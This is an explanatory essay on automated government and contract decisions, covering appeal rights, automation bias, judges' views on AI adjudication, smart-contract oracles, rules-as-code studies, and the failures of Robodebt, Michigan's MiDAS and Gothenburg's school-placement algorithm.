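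Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22. The Act allows most significant decisions to be automated, with tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as medical records. An organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, have a human intervene and contest it. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when no human was meaningfully involved, so an official can't avoid these safeguards by clicking "approve" without reading.

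Neither the European nor the British right to human intervention guarantees a full appeal, because the human may work for the organisation that made the decision. A bank clerk who can correct a typing error but must otherwise follow the bank's model can do little for someone whose complaint is about the model. People can still go to a regulator or a court, though few will do that over a €10 phone contract.

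### Who appeals, and who wins

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide public health cover to older and disabled Americans, and often require patients to get approval before treatment. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that these insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and 81.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Some insurers use algorithms in these decisions, but KFF's figures do not separate out the refusals that involved them.

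Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 117 led to an appeal and 96 of those changed the result. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other 883 refusals were correct. If they all were, insurers wrongly refused about 10 per cent and the appeals corrected every mistake. If they were as bad as the refusals that people appealed, about 82 per cent of all refusals were wrong and nearly nine in ten of those mistakes stood. The true share is probably somewhere between, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, though having an energetic doctor also makes an appeal more likely. A reversal does not always mean that the insurer made a mistake, because the doctor may have sent a missing document with the appeal.

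The pattern is similar for human decisions about Britain's Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for disabled people. Government statistics show that claimants have won roughly two-thirds of the cases tribunals have decided in recent years, while fewer than one in ten initial decisions lead to an appeal. Claimants must ask the department to reconsider before they can go to the tribunal, and some presumably give up at that point.

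These figures are evidence that appeals help those who make them. They also suggest that a government should not treat a failure to appeal as agreement. Independent reviewers could learn more by auditing a random sample of the 883 refusals that nobody appealed. If they found that 20 per cent of the sample were wrong, there would be about 177 mistakes among the 883, and appeals would have corrected only 96 of 273 mistakes in total.

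Low appeal rates also weaken the incentive to decide carefully. If an insurer wrongly refuses 100 treatments costing $1,000 each and reverses ten of them on appeal, it still saves $90,000. Unless the insurer also had a reputation to protect, a penalty for each reversal would have to exceed $9,000 to make wrongful refusals unprofitable. A government department also saves money when it wrongly refuses people who won't appeal.

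Appeals protect more people when benefits continue until somebody has heard the case, and far fewer when people have to prove the computer wrong, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. Governments partly decide how hard it is to appeal. They could, for example, send every refusal that would leave someone without income to a human reviewer without waiting for an appeal.

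### Whether the human reviewer can disagree

Many laws rely on people to oversee automated decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies may even do harm, because a nominal human check makes a faulty algorithm look safe to adopt and lets its developers and the agency shift blame to the official using it. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, then open that evidence to public review before using the system.

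Experiments support some of this pessimism. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine despite good evidence that it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that alerted them to important events, but it missed a few that were plainly visible on reliable gauges. Students without the computer responded correctly to 97 per cent of those events, while those with it managed 59 per cent.

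Public officials do not always behave like those students. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave participants in the Netherlands a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human expert. In three experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over discriminatory benefit decisions, which may have made them unusually wary. Participants may also have deferred too much to both the algorithm and the expert.

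Sir Geoffrey Vos, who headed civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, predicted in an August 2026 lecture that a judge given 1,000 machine recommendations to review would inevitably end up approving them because of pressure on time and money (Legal Cheek, *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge*, 2026). A judge with 80 hours for the task could spend just under five minutes on each case.

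If people can appeal, the judge can spend the same total time on only those who object. If 120 of the 1,000 people did, she could give each of them 40 minutes. The appellants would also help her, since they know their own circumstances and have every reason to point out what the program missed. Green's criticism and Vos's warning therefore apply much more strongly to a human who signs off every decision than to one who hears appeals, though Citron's hearing officers show that they can apply to appeals too.

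The difference is also a partial reply to the argument that a reviewer who is less accurate than the program should never overrule it. Suppose a program gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, while a human judge would get 100 wrong. If the judge decided every case again, she would double the errors. But suppose 100 people appeal, 40 of whom the program treated wrongly, and the judge gets one appeal in ten wrong. She corrects 36 of the 40 mistakes and wrongly reverses 6 of the 60 correct decisions, which reduces the total from 50 errors to 20.

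This works because appeals include a much higher proportion of mistakes than decisions as a whole. If only ten of the 100 appellants had good cases, the judge would correct nine errors and introduce nine new ones. Appeals reduce errors here only if the share of appellants with good cases exceeds the judge's error rate. Making appeals free and effortless would bring in more people whose cases the program got wrong, but also more who just hope for a second chance. An agency can check whether its reviewers are reducing errors by mixing old cases with known answers into their workload.

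### Starting with small claims

Senior British judges have begun to say publicly where they might accept machine decisions. According to Hilborne's *Sales* (2026), Lord Sales, now deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, said in a November 2026 speech that low-value civil disputes were an "obvious possible field of experimentation" and that serious criminal cases were "a very different matter".

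Sales described two legal routes to letting AI decide cases. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, but courts already allow people to waive some of its protection if they do so voluntarily and know what they are giving up, so the parties to a certain kind of dispute could agree to let AI decide it. Alternatively, AI could make the first decision, as a specialist, under the supervision of a human court. The European Court of Human Rights already accepts this arrangement for some decisions by specialist officials, and Sales suggested it might suit regulation, planning and welfare.

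Vos was firmer about consent. He expects people to accept machine decisions in small disputes because they are cheap and quick, and he cited eBay, which he said handles 60 million disputes a year, 90 per cent of them without human intervention. But he said that courts may be unable to impose such decisions on unwilling parties, and that replacing judges should require legislation. *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims*, in Local Government Lawyer, reports that he has also questioned whether a machine could ever be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that Article 6 requires. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Lord Briggs, another Supreme Court judge, also thinks small online consumer claims may be suitable for AI, but said in May 2026 that how far courts use it is a democratic choice and not one for judges.

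Part of the pressure to automate comes from AI itself. Sales fears that people using AI to write legal claims are flooding the courts, and that the courts may need AI to deal with them. A person who must wait two years for a judge to decide a £300 claim has in practice no hearing, so even a mediocre machine could leave her better off if she could appeal its decision.

Welfare is a harder case than Sales's list might suggest. A claimant cannot apply to a different government, so her consent would mean little, and by the reasoning in *Mathews* she has far more to lose than someone disputing a £300 purchase. Sales's second route would not need her consent, but it would depend almost entirely on the human court. If one claimant in ten reaches that court, as with British disability benefits, the automated decision is final for the other nine.

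Sales also worries about the quality of that supervision. According to Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, he warns that the danger of automation bias grows as AI becomes more reliable, until the human who is supposed to check it is only a rubber stamp. An official who encounters a mistake only twice a year may well miss it, because he is less alert than one who sees mistakes every day.

In the longer term, people may lose the ability to recognise a wrong answer. Sales described how junior lawyers learn by reading 50 cases, drafting a note and having somebody more experienced criticise it. If AI does this work, a firm saves money now but has fewer experts in ten years. He sees the same risk for judges who stop researching and writing. He proposes training some lawyers and judges without AI for part of their education, though they would be fewer and more expensive to train. A country that automated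 its courts to save money might be tempted to cut this training first, since the damage would take years to appear.

### When a judge is accused of letting AI decide

Human courts already face claims that a judge let AI decide a case. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant sued a state judge in federal court in Nevada, claiming that she had relied entirely on AI in ruling against him. American judges are immune from suits for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. The litigant argued that a ruling made without any human thought was not a judicial act. In August 2026, Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed his case because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, however the judge reaches it.

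The federal court did not decide whether the accusation was true. Volokh points out in Reason that the judge would be immune even if it were. The litigant could still raise his complaint in a state appeal, ask a higher court for a special order against the judge, or pursue it through disciplinary proceedings. Discipline might punish the judge, but only an appeal or a special order could change her ruling.

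The case qualifies Tasioulas's claim that a human judge takes responsibility for her decision. A judge can sign an opinion she did not write and owe the losing party nothing, so her answerability to that party depends heavily on whether someone above her can reverse the decision. Judicial immunity makes sense partly because appeals exist. Judges who had to pay for their mistakes would have reason to favour whichever party was more likely to sue, and an appeal can correct a mistake without making judges fear a lawsuit.

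An appeal court can reverse a legal error without knowing whether a person or a program made it. Errors of fact are more difficult, because appeal judges usually defer to the trial judge, who saw the witnesses, about which of them to believe. If a program actually made those findings from a transcript, that reason for deference disappears, but the appeal court will keep deferring unless somebody tells it. In a British tax case in 2025, the judge disclosed his use of AI unprompted. Burges Salmon reports that his decision explained that he had used AI to summarise documents, treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. The judges in the Los Angeles pilot don't have to tell the parties that they used AI, so a litigant there could lose an appeal on the facts because the higher court deferred to findings that no human had made.

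## Whether rules can be written completely enough to run by themselves

The harm from abolishing appeals depends partly on how often a country's rules produce unforeseen bad results. If careful drafting could prevent nearly all of these, judges would have little to do except correct factual mistakes.

It is easy to write a rule that gives an answer in every case. Ana and Ben's escrow contract does this with the clause "otherwise refund the buyer", which applies unless delivery is reported within seven days. It is hard to write a rule whose answers people will still accept in situations they never thought about.

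### Vehicles in the park

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it applies to a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules "open texture". A general word has a core of clear cases and a surrounding penumbra, where its meaning does not settle the answer and somebody has to choose. *Algorithms and Regulation* (2021) explains that Hart thought nobody could write rules that never call for such a choice.

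His two reasons were that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and that they have not fully decided what they want. A council that bans cars to keep a park quiet has not considered how much quiet it would give up so that children can drive toy cars, and it can only decide once somebody raises the question.

A programmer could remove the doubt about what counts as a vehicle by defining one as anything with wheels and a motor of more than 250 watts. Every object would be either allowed or banned. But the definition would ban a powerful electric wheelchair and allow a coach and horses. Hart knew that lawmakers could fix the meaning of a word in advance like this, but thought they would be deciding blindly about cases they did not yet understand.

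Fuller replied with the case of veterans who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, but a ban meant to keep the park safe and quiet has no obvious reason to cover it. If Fuller is right, even with a perfect definition of "vehicle", a program could not determine when to apply the rule.

### Contracts that leave things out

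Economists reach a similar conclusion by counting costs. They call a contract incomplete if it fails to state what the parties should do in some situation that matters to them. Suppose a programmer would charge Ana and Ben 5 tokens to add a term about cracked frames to their escrow contract. If one bicycle in a hundred arrives with a cracked frame and the buyer loses 100 tokens when it does, the term is worth only 1 token to Ana on average, so she and Ben are right to leave it out even though they have thought of the problem.

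If 10,000 buyers use the same contract, however, the term still costs 5 tokens to write and saves them about 10,000 tokens in total. A government whose rules apply to millions of people can therefore justify writing terms for much rarer events than Ana and Ben can. This is a good argument against inferring from private contracts that public rules must have many gaps, but it does not help with events that nobody has imagined.

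Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that because contracts are incomplete, it matters who has the right to decide what they leave open. In their theory, the asset's owner has that right. Once an escrow contract is running as code, nobody has it, and any case the contract doesn't specifically cover falls under its "otherwise" clause.

Businesses often handle gaps in contracts flexibly. A shop may accept a late delivery from a long-standing supplier, whatever the contract requires. Zou thinks any account of smart contracts should start from how people make and keep agreements in practice, including the social setting. *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2020) compares smart contracts with electronic data interchange, a 1970s technology that was also supposed to make contracting more efficient. Commentators expected it to revolutionise trade too, but firms still write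 contracts in ordinary language.

### Trying to repair the escrow

After the trouble with the cracked frame, Ana and Ben could try to fix their contract by having an inspector report on the bicycle and letting the program pay Ben only if the bicycle is undamaged. But then Ben would lose the whole price over a scratch in the paint. They could add a list of deductions, with 5 tokens for a scratch and 60 for a cracked frame. Somebody would still have to decide whether a thin line in the metal is a scratch or a crack, and whether it was there before Ana rode the bicycle into a wall.

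Late delivery can hurt the seller. If a storm closes the road and the bicycle arrives on the eighth day, the program has already refunded Ana, so she has both the bicycle and her 100 tokens. A longer deadline would make this rarer but not prevent it. An exception for storms would need an oracle for the weather and somebody to judge whether the storm or Ben's late packing caused the delay.

False reports are easier to reduce. Suppose a tracking system wrongly reports delivery for 2 per cent of parcels that never arrive, and fails to report it for 2 per cent of those that do. If the contract requires two such systems, working independently, to report delivery, buyers pay for only 0.04 per cent of missing parcels. But Ben goes unpaid for almost 4 per cent of the parcels he delivers, because either system can miss one. If both systems copy the same courier's scans, the second adds no protection.

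An oracle also has to interpret the contract. *All smart contracts are ambiguous* (Grimmelmann, 2019) discusses an American case about a contract for 100,000 pounds of chicken. The buyer thought "chicken" meant young birds fit for frying, while the seller thought it meant any chicken. The court looked at dictionaries, negotiations in English and German, trade practice and market prices. It found evidence on both sides and ruled against the buyer for failing to prove its reading. The court too had an "otherwise" rule, but used it only after hearing the arguments. If a smart contract had governed the sale, its oracle's decision about what counted as chicken would have been final.

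### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

A speed limit seems ideal for automatic enforcement, since a computer only has to compare two numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, Gregory Conti and John Nelson tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, presented in 2013. They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and had 52 programmers separately write software to issue tickets for the drive.

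According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point and had two weeks. The researchers asked one group to follow the letter of the law and another to follow its intent. A third group received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

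The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that, for the same drive, some programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver speeds for ten minutes straight, the stricter programs would issue 600 tickets. Speeding laws had not settled what to do with continuous readings, because a police officer with a speed gun does not produce them. Hills also pushed the car over the limit when the driver had set its cruise control exactly at the limit.

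Afterwards, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would like to drive on roads policed by their own software. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all but one said no, and that the other said yes, provided she could build in an exemption for herself.

The experiment shows that programmers without legal training fill gaps in a law very differently from one another, but not that automating a speed limit is impossible. The researchers recommended careful specifications and testing. A legislature could specify one ticket for each unbroken stretch of at least ten seconds at more than five miles per hour over the limit, and competent programmers' systems would issue nearly the same number of tickets. But drivers would soon learn about the five-mile-per-hour allowance and treat the higher speed as the limit, and the specification would still have no exception for emergencies.

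Copying a law exactly into code can also change its effect. Suppose lawmakers set a speeding fine of $200 when the police caught one speeding driver in a hundred. Each offence then cost a driver $2 on average, but it costs $200 if an automated system catches everyone. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, point out that many laws assume some leniency. They recommend that governments automating one stage of enforcement preserve human discretion at another, for example by having a person review the tickets a camera produces.

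Rule by protocol would not allow that review. Lawmakers could lower the fine or write some leniency into the code, as when a red-light camera ignores cars that enter a junction within one or two tenths of a second after the light turns red. The grace period helps drivers who are slightly late, but not those with an unusual excuse.

### Three lawyers encode a statute

Legal training does not remove the differences. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia each spent up to seven and a half hours turning the same four sections of the country's Copyright Act into code. The sections let people use protected works for purposes such as research, criticism, parody and news reporting. The three had worked together before but could not communicate during the task.

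The researchers compared the basic statements in each person's code, such as "the use is for research", and the if-then rules built from them. The three then met for two hours to agree on basic statements for three other sections, which they encoded separately in the second week. The researchers compared the code again after tidying it, for example by making names and tenses consistent.

| Average overlap between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
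|---|---|---|
| Basic statements, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Basic statements, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| If-then rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| If-then rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

These figures exaggerate the legal disagreement. One coder may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two, though both programs will always give the same result. But the coders also interpreted the law differently, and tidying the code could not fix that. A better test would run the three programs on the same hundred disputes and count how often they give different winners. With only three coders and different sections each week, the study also can't show precisely how much the meeting helped.

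In *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) report similar trouble coding an Australian law that makes financial companies define which customers a product is meant for. A plain reading of a clause sometimes gave no definite answer, so their coders had to look beyond it, and the answer could depend on whether they prioritized the wording, consistency with other law or the regulator's aims. Burdon and colleagues want coders to make such choices deliberately instead of assuming that the text has one obvious meaning. They also cite an analysis that found 48 possible readings of a two-sentence provision.

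Those readings came from syntactic ambiguity, meaning that readers can group the words in more than one way. Suppose a benefit is for "people over 60 and disabled or caring for a relative". A 45-year-old who cares for her mother qualifies if the drafter meant "(over 60 and disabled) or caring", but not if he meant "over 60 and (disabled or caring)". To write the rule in code, the drafter has to choose where to put the brackets.

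This is an advantage of writing law in code. A legislature that drafts the code alongside the statute can find the ambiguity and decide what to do about the 45-year-old before she applies, while a contractor who converts the statute years later may make that choice without realizing it. But neither can use brackets to settle whether phoning her mother every evening counts as "caring".

### What the code means

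Grimmelmann argues that even the meaning of code depends on agreement among people, because a program does not determine what its own symbols mean. In the programming language Python, 3/2 equals 1 in version 2.7.15, where the slash drops the remainder, and 1.5 in version 3.7.1. Suppose a housing program divides the number of children by two and rounds any fraction up to get the number of bedrooms. A family with three children gets one bedroom under the old version and two under the new one, although nobody has changed the program.

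Blockchain users sometimes disagree about such changes. In 2017, Bitcoin's users could not agree on whether to allow larger blocks, and the chain split in two. A 32-megabyte block is now valid on Bitcoin Cash but not on Bitcoin, so its validity depends on which community's rules apply. The fork after the attack on The DAO also left two chains, with different records of who owned the money.

Grimmelmann refutes the claim that code cannot be ambiguous. His argument is weaker against the more modest claim that code is clearer than legal language, and he accepts that smart contracts may turn out to be more predictable than legal ones. People often argue about what "reasonable" means and very rarely about what a division sign means. But someone must choose which version of the software a government runs, and a family that lost a bedroom because of that choice would have good reason to complain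 that the law had changed.

### Paying people to agree

Some blockchain designers accept that code cannot settle every question, and pay strangers to settle the rest. On Kleros, people who want to be jurors deposit tokens, and the software draws jurors at random, with better odds for larger deposits. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee and some of the minority's deposits. The loser can appeal to a jury a little over twice as large, but must pay for it. If each juror cost 10 tokens, Ana and Ben could start with three jurors for 30 tokens and appeal to seven for 70. The next appeal, to fifteen jurors, would cost 150 tokens, more than the price of the bicycle.

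UMA, an oracle, uses a similar principle on a larger scale. It settles bets on Polymarket, a website where people buy shares in the outcome of an event. Each share pays $1 if its outcome happens and nothing otherwise. Under the procedure Fortune (2024) described, somebody proposed a result, and anyone could challenge it within two hours by posting a bond. If the dispute continued, the holders of UMA's tokens voted on the answer. The $3.6 billion market on the 2024 American presidential election went through this system after news outlets had called the result.

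A market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April 2025 resolved as "yes", although Ukraine and the United States had not officially agreed to anything. According to CoinDesk (2025), people had bet about $7 million, and proposing a result required a bond of only $750. The market's estimate of the chance of "yes" jumped from 9 per cent to 100 per cent between 24 and 25 March. The two countries signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

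Someone who bought 100,000 "yes" shares at 9 cents each would have paid $9,000 and received $100,000. Someone who bought the same number of "no" shares at 91 cents each would have lost $91,000. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that one large holder of UMA tokens cast many of the "yes" votes. Polymarket admitted that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to refund them.

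Many users suspected the large holder of manipulating the vote, which is plausible but unproven. Ukrainian officials had accepted draft terms in February, before the planned signing collapsed, so a voter could have honestly thought that Ukraine had "agreed". That would make the dispute an example of open texture. Either way, the procedure is worrying because the voters could have had money on the result. A judge in that position would have to withdraw from the case, but the software cannot reliably identify token holders who have also placed bets.

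Even voters who have placed no bets may have little reason to tell the truth. Suppose a voter gains r if she votes with the majority and loses s if she does not, and thinks "yes" will win with probability p. On average, voting "yes" earns her pr − (1 − p)s, while voting "no" earns her (1 − p)r − ps. The difference is

(2p − 1)(r + s)

This is positive whenever p is above one half, so she should vote "yes" if she expects "yes" to win, whether or not Ukraine agreed to a deal. If all voters expect the same answer to win, each does best by voting for it, even if it is false. Grimmelmann describes the hope behind such systems as being that truth will be the more obvious answer to agree on.

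A large holder can change how others expect a vote to go. If one person controls 30 per cent of the votes and is sure to vote "yes", then "yes" wins with just over two-sevenths of the remaining votes. A voter who knows the true answer is "no" may still vote "yes" because she expects enough of the others to do so.

A briber might not even have to pay. In 2015, Buterin described roughly the following attack. Suppose voters earn 10 tokens for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise, and someone credibly promises 11 tokens to anyone who votes "yes" if "yes" loses. Voting "yes" now earns 10 tokens if "yes" wins and 11 if it loses, while voting "no" earns nothing if "yes" wins and 10 if it loses. Everyone does better by voting "yes" whatever the others do, so "yes" wins and the briber owes nothing.

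The main protection against false results is that voters hold tokens whose value depends on people trusting the system. A holder with $10 million of tokens who expects a false result to reduce their price by 1 per cent would lose $100,000, so he would not cheat for a profit of $91,000 but might for $1 million. An appeal to a larger jury, as on Kleros, also makes bribery harder, because the briber has to convince people that he can pay more voters and that his answer will survive the appeal. But the jurors in each new round still have a reason to vote for whichever answer they expect to win.

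### Arithmetic and language models

Many rules do not need voters or judges to interpret them in ordinary cases. *Algorithms and Regulation* observes that tax and social security laws often consist of detailed calculations meant to leave officials little discretion, and that agencies usually already have the data. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) describes M++, a programming language that researchers designed for the French tax code. M++ programs follow the structure of the tax law, and the language makes it easier to prove that they calculate correctly.

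A proof of that kind begins after somebody has classified the facts. A program can apply a 20 per cent rate to an income of €30,000 without error, but it cannot tell from the arithmetic whether the €5,000 a man received from his brother was income, a loan or a gift. If the tax office wrongly classifies it as income, he will be charged €1,000 too much even though the calculation is correct. In a discussion reported by Robohub, the law professor Harry Surden noted that TurboTax, a popular American tax-preparation program, already depends on many such judgements, which the tax authority accepts more or less without question.

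Language models can make these classifications. Ana and Ben could put a fixed model in charge of their escrow and ask it whether the bicycle arrived in the condition a reasonable buyer would expect. The model could use photographs and both sides' accounts to tell a scratch from a cracked frame. It could also distinguish Fuller's memorial from a delivery van. This largely answers the objection that programs can follow only precise rules.

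Using a model still leaves room for discretion. Whoever writes the model's instructions decides whether it should follow the wording of a rule or its purpose, and how to resolve doubtful cases. The model's developers also influence its answers when they train it. But both make these choices before they know about Ana and Ben, so they are less able to favour one of them than a UMA voter who has already placed a bet. By Buterin's reasoning about the veil of ignorance, discretion is safer at this earlier stage.

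The same choices affect far more people, though. Suppose landlords and tenants have 50,000 disputes a year over deposits of $500. A line in the instructions that tips one dispute in ten towards the landlord would be worth $2.5 million a year to landlords, so they have a strong reason to lobby for it. A tenant with $500 at stake has much less reason to pay an expert to look for the line, and without an appeal nobody could get it removed by challenging a single decision.

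In *AI and Microdirectives*, Schneier and Penney fear that AI could turn the law into an enormous number of commands, each for one person in one situation. A defendant challenging the AI's interpretation could not read all the commands relevant to his case, or easily check whether other people had been treated the same way. He could ask the model in advance what it would decide, which most people cannot ask a judge, but only about facts he had already thought of.

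A fixed model has much the same difficulty with the future as Hart's lawmakers. If somebody invents a new way of getting around a park in 2040, a model trained in 2026 will still give an answer about whether the vehicle ban applies, but that answer will be based on how people wrote about vehicles before the invention existed. The people who use the park in 2040 might want a different answer.

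## What happened when automated errors were hard to challenge

A program that misapplies a rule to one person will misapply it to everyone in the same position. Authorities in Australia, Michigan and Gothenburg used software with faults of this kind and relied on its results for months or years. None of these systems was rule by protocol, because officials could have switched them off at any time and the people affected could at least try to appeal to a tribunal or court. The cases are therefore evidence about weak appeals, and a country with no appeals might do worse.

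### Robodebt

Australia pays income support by the fortnight, and the law reduces each payment according to what the person earned in that fortnight. To recover money from people who had declared too little, the Department of Human Services had long compared what recipients declared with what employers reported to the tax office, often as a single total for the year. When the two did not match, an official would check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for exact figures. Officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way.

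From September 2016, after a pilot, the department automated most of this work in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A program prompted the person to explain the mismatch online. If she did not reply, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the program divided that total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a legal blog post, reproduces the overview from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry into what went wrong.

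An example with invented rates shows the error. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a claimant earns above A$150. Mia is out of work for half the year and claims the benefit for 13 fortnights. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the whole year.

| | What happened | What the program assumed |
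|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings in each fortnight off benefit | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due in each fortnight on benefit | A$500 | A$75 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |

The A$75 is 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150). Mia followed every rule and owes nothing, but the program calculates a debt of A$5,525. Robodebt usually added a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the total to A$6,077.50.

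A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, claimed the benefit in 13 of them and declared no earnings really would owe A$5,525. His annual total is the same as Mia's, so nobody could tell from that total which of them broke the rules. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed government data for the commission, found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

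Mia could have disproved the debt with payslips. But the scheme checked income from as far back as about five years, the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. The department left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to make people respond online, and its debt notices did not explain the calculation. Many people had moved and never got a letter. Others logged on and confirmed the annual total, which was correct, without any warning that the program would use their answer to create a debt. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

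Some people appealed their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department complied in those cases but kept using averaging for other people. It did not ask a higher level of the tribunal to settle the question. First-level decisions were also unpublished, which made them easier to ignore.

The same thing nearly happened in the Federal Court. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish it. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping that her case would end, rather than defend averaging and risk a ruling against the whole scheme. This made financial sense, since the refunds it eventually paid averaged about A$1,960 a person, while giving up averaging altogether cost hundreds of millions.

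Masterton's case did prompt the department to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who agreed in September 2019 that averaging was not enough to base a debt on. In November, the government settled a second case, *Amato*, and accepted a court declaration to that effect. It stopped basing debts on averaging alone about three years after the first wave of newspaper stories about people who owed nothing.

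The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. A class action brought another A$112 million in compensation. The claimants reopened that settlement after the commission uncovered new evidence, and the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million on 23 June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of that, an average of A$3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says they should receive the money before the end of 2026, so some will have waited ten years.

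SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, although the original package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. The A$2.4 billion includes repayments, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*, so part of it was never the government's money. Refunds could not undo the worst harm, which included at least three suicides that the commission linked to the scheme.

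### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud. According to Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, the state laid off agency staff and introduced a $46 million program called MiDAS. If the information about a claim was inconsistent, the program treated this as evidence of illegal conduct and automatically made a finding against the claimant. But inconsistencies can have innocent causes, such as an employer recording the wrong date for a worker's last day. Fraud normally requires dishonesty, which mismatched dates alone don't show.

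The agency could take the money from people's tax refunds and wages, and it added a penalty of four times the amount they supposedly owed. Someone accused of taking $2,000 too much would have to pay $10,000 plus interest. Between 2013 and 2015, the system falsely accused more than 40,000 people, about 1,100 of whom filed for bankruptcy.

Ng gives the error rate as 93 per cent, which is presumably the share of fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of all claims that the program mishandled. Because fraud is rare, a program can be right about most people and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claimants are dishonest. A program that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 12 per cent of the honest claimants will flag 900 dishonest people and 11,880 honest ones. Its fraud findings are then wrong 93 per cent of the time, even though it correctly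 cleared 88 per cent of honest claimants.

In that example, having a person check each accusation before the agency acted on it would take little staff time. Officials would examine 12,780 claims instead of 100,000, and at 15 minutes each, two officials could do it in about a year. Some cases would need longer, but even a quick check should catch many obvious errors, such as a wrong date.

In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to stop using the program's automated functions without human review and to reverse and refund certain fraud findings. Five years later, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the state's highest court allowed people to sue state agencies for damages for violating their constitutional rights. The class action settled for $20 million in January 2023, almost ten years after the earliest false accusations. Split equally among 40,000 people, that would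 have been $500 each, far too little to compensate someone who had lost a home.

### School places in Gothenburg

In 2020, the Swedish city of Gothenburg used an algorithm for the first time to assign children to schools. *Algorithmic Rule* (Vinge and Fjaestad, 2025) includes an account by Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher whose son was one of the children. Swedish law gives parents the school they choose unless that would keep another child out of a nearby school. If the city ranks children by distance, it must use the walking or cycling distance. The program measured in a straight line, although a wide river runs through the city. It sent about a hundred children from one central district to schools across the river, which they could reach only by combining trams, buses and boats.

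An error in one placement also affects other children, because they compete for the same places. Suppose a school on the north bank has one place left. Alva lives on the south bank, 900 metres away in a straight line but five kilometres on foot. Nils lives on the north bank, 1.2 kilometres away in a straight line and 1.5 on foot. The place should go to Nils, but the program gives it to Alva because it measures in a straight line. Nils then gets a place at his second choice, which would otherwise have gone to Elsa. If Nils appeals, the first school may be able to add a place for him, but Elsa is still at the wrong school and her parents don't know why.

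Parents could see only their own child's placement. Kronblad and her neighbours realised something was wrong when they compared results and found that four children from one block had places at four different schools. The city admitted that it had broken its own rule against placing children more than eight kilometres from school, and offered to help the 450 children affected. The offer left out children wrongly placed at schools less than eight kilometres away.

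Kronblad asked a court to declare the whole placement process unlawful, so that the city would have to place everyone again. She did not contest her son's own placement, because she thought individual appeals would help only children whose parents had the knowledge and determination to bring them, and would leave the algorithm unchanged.

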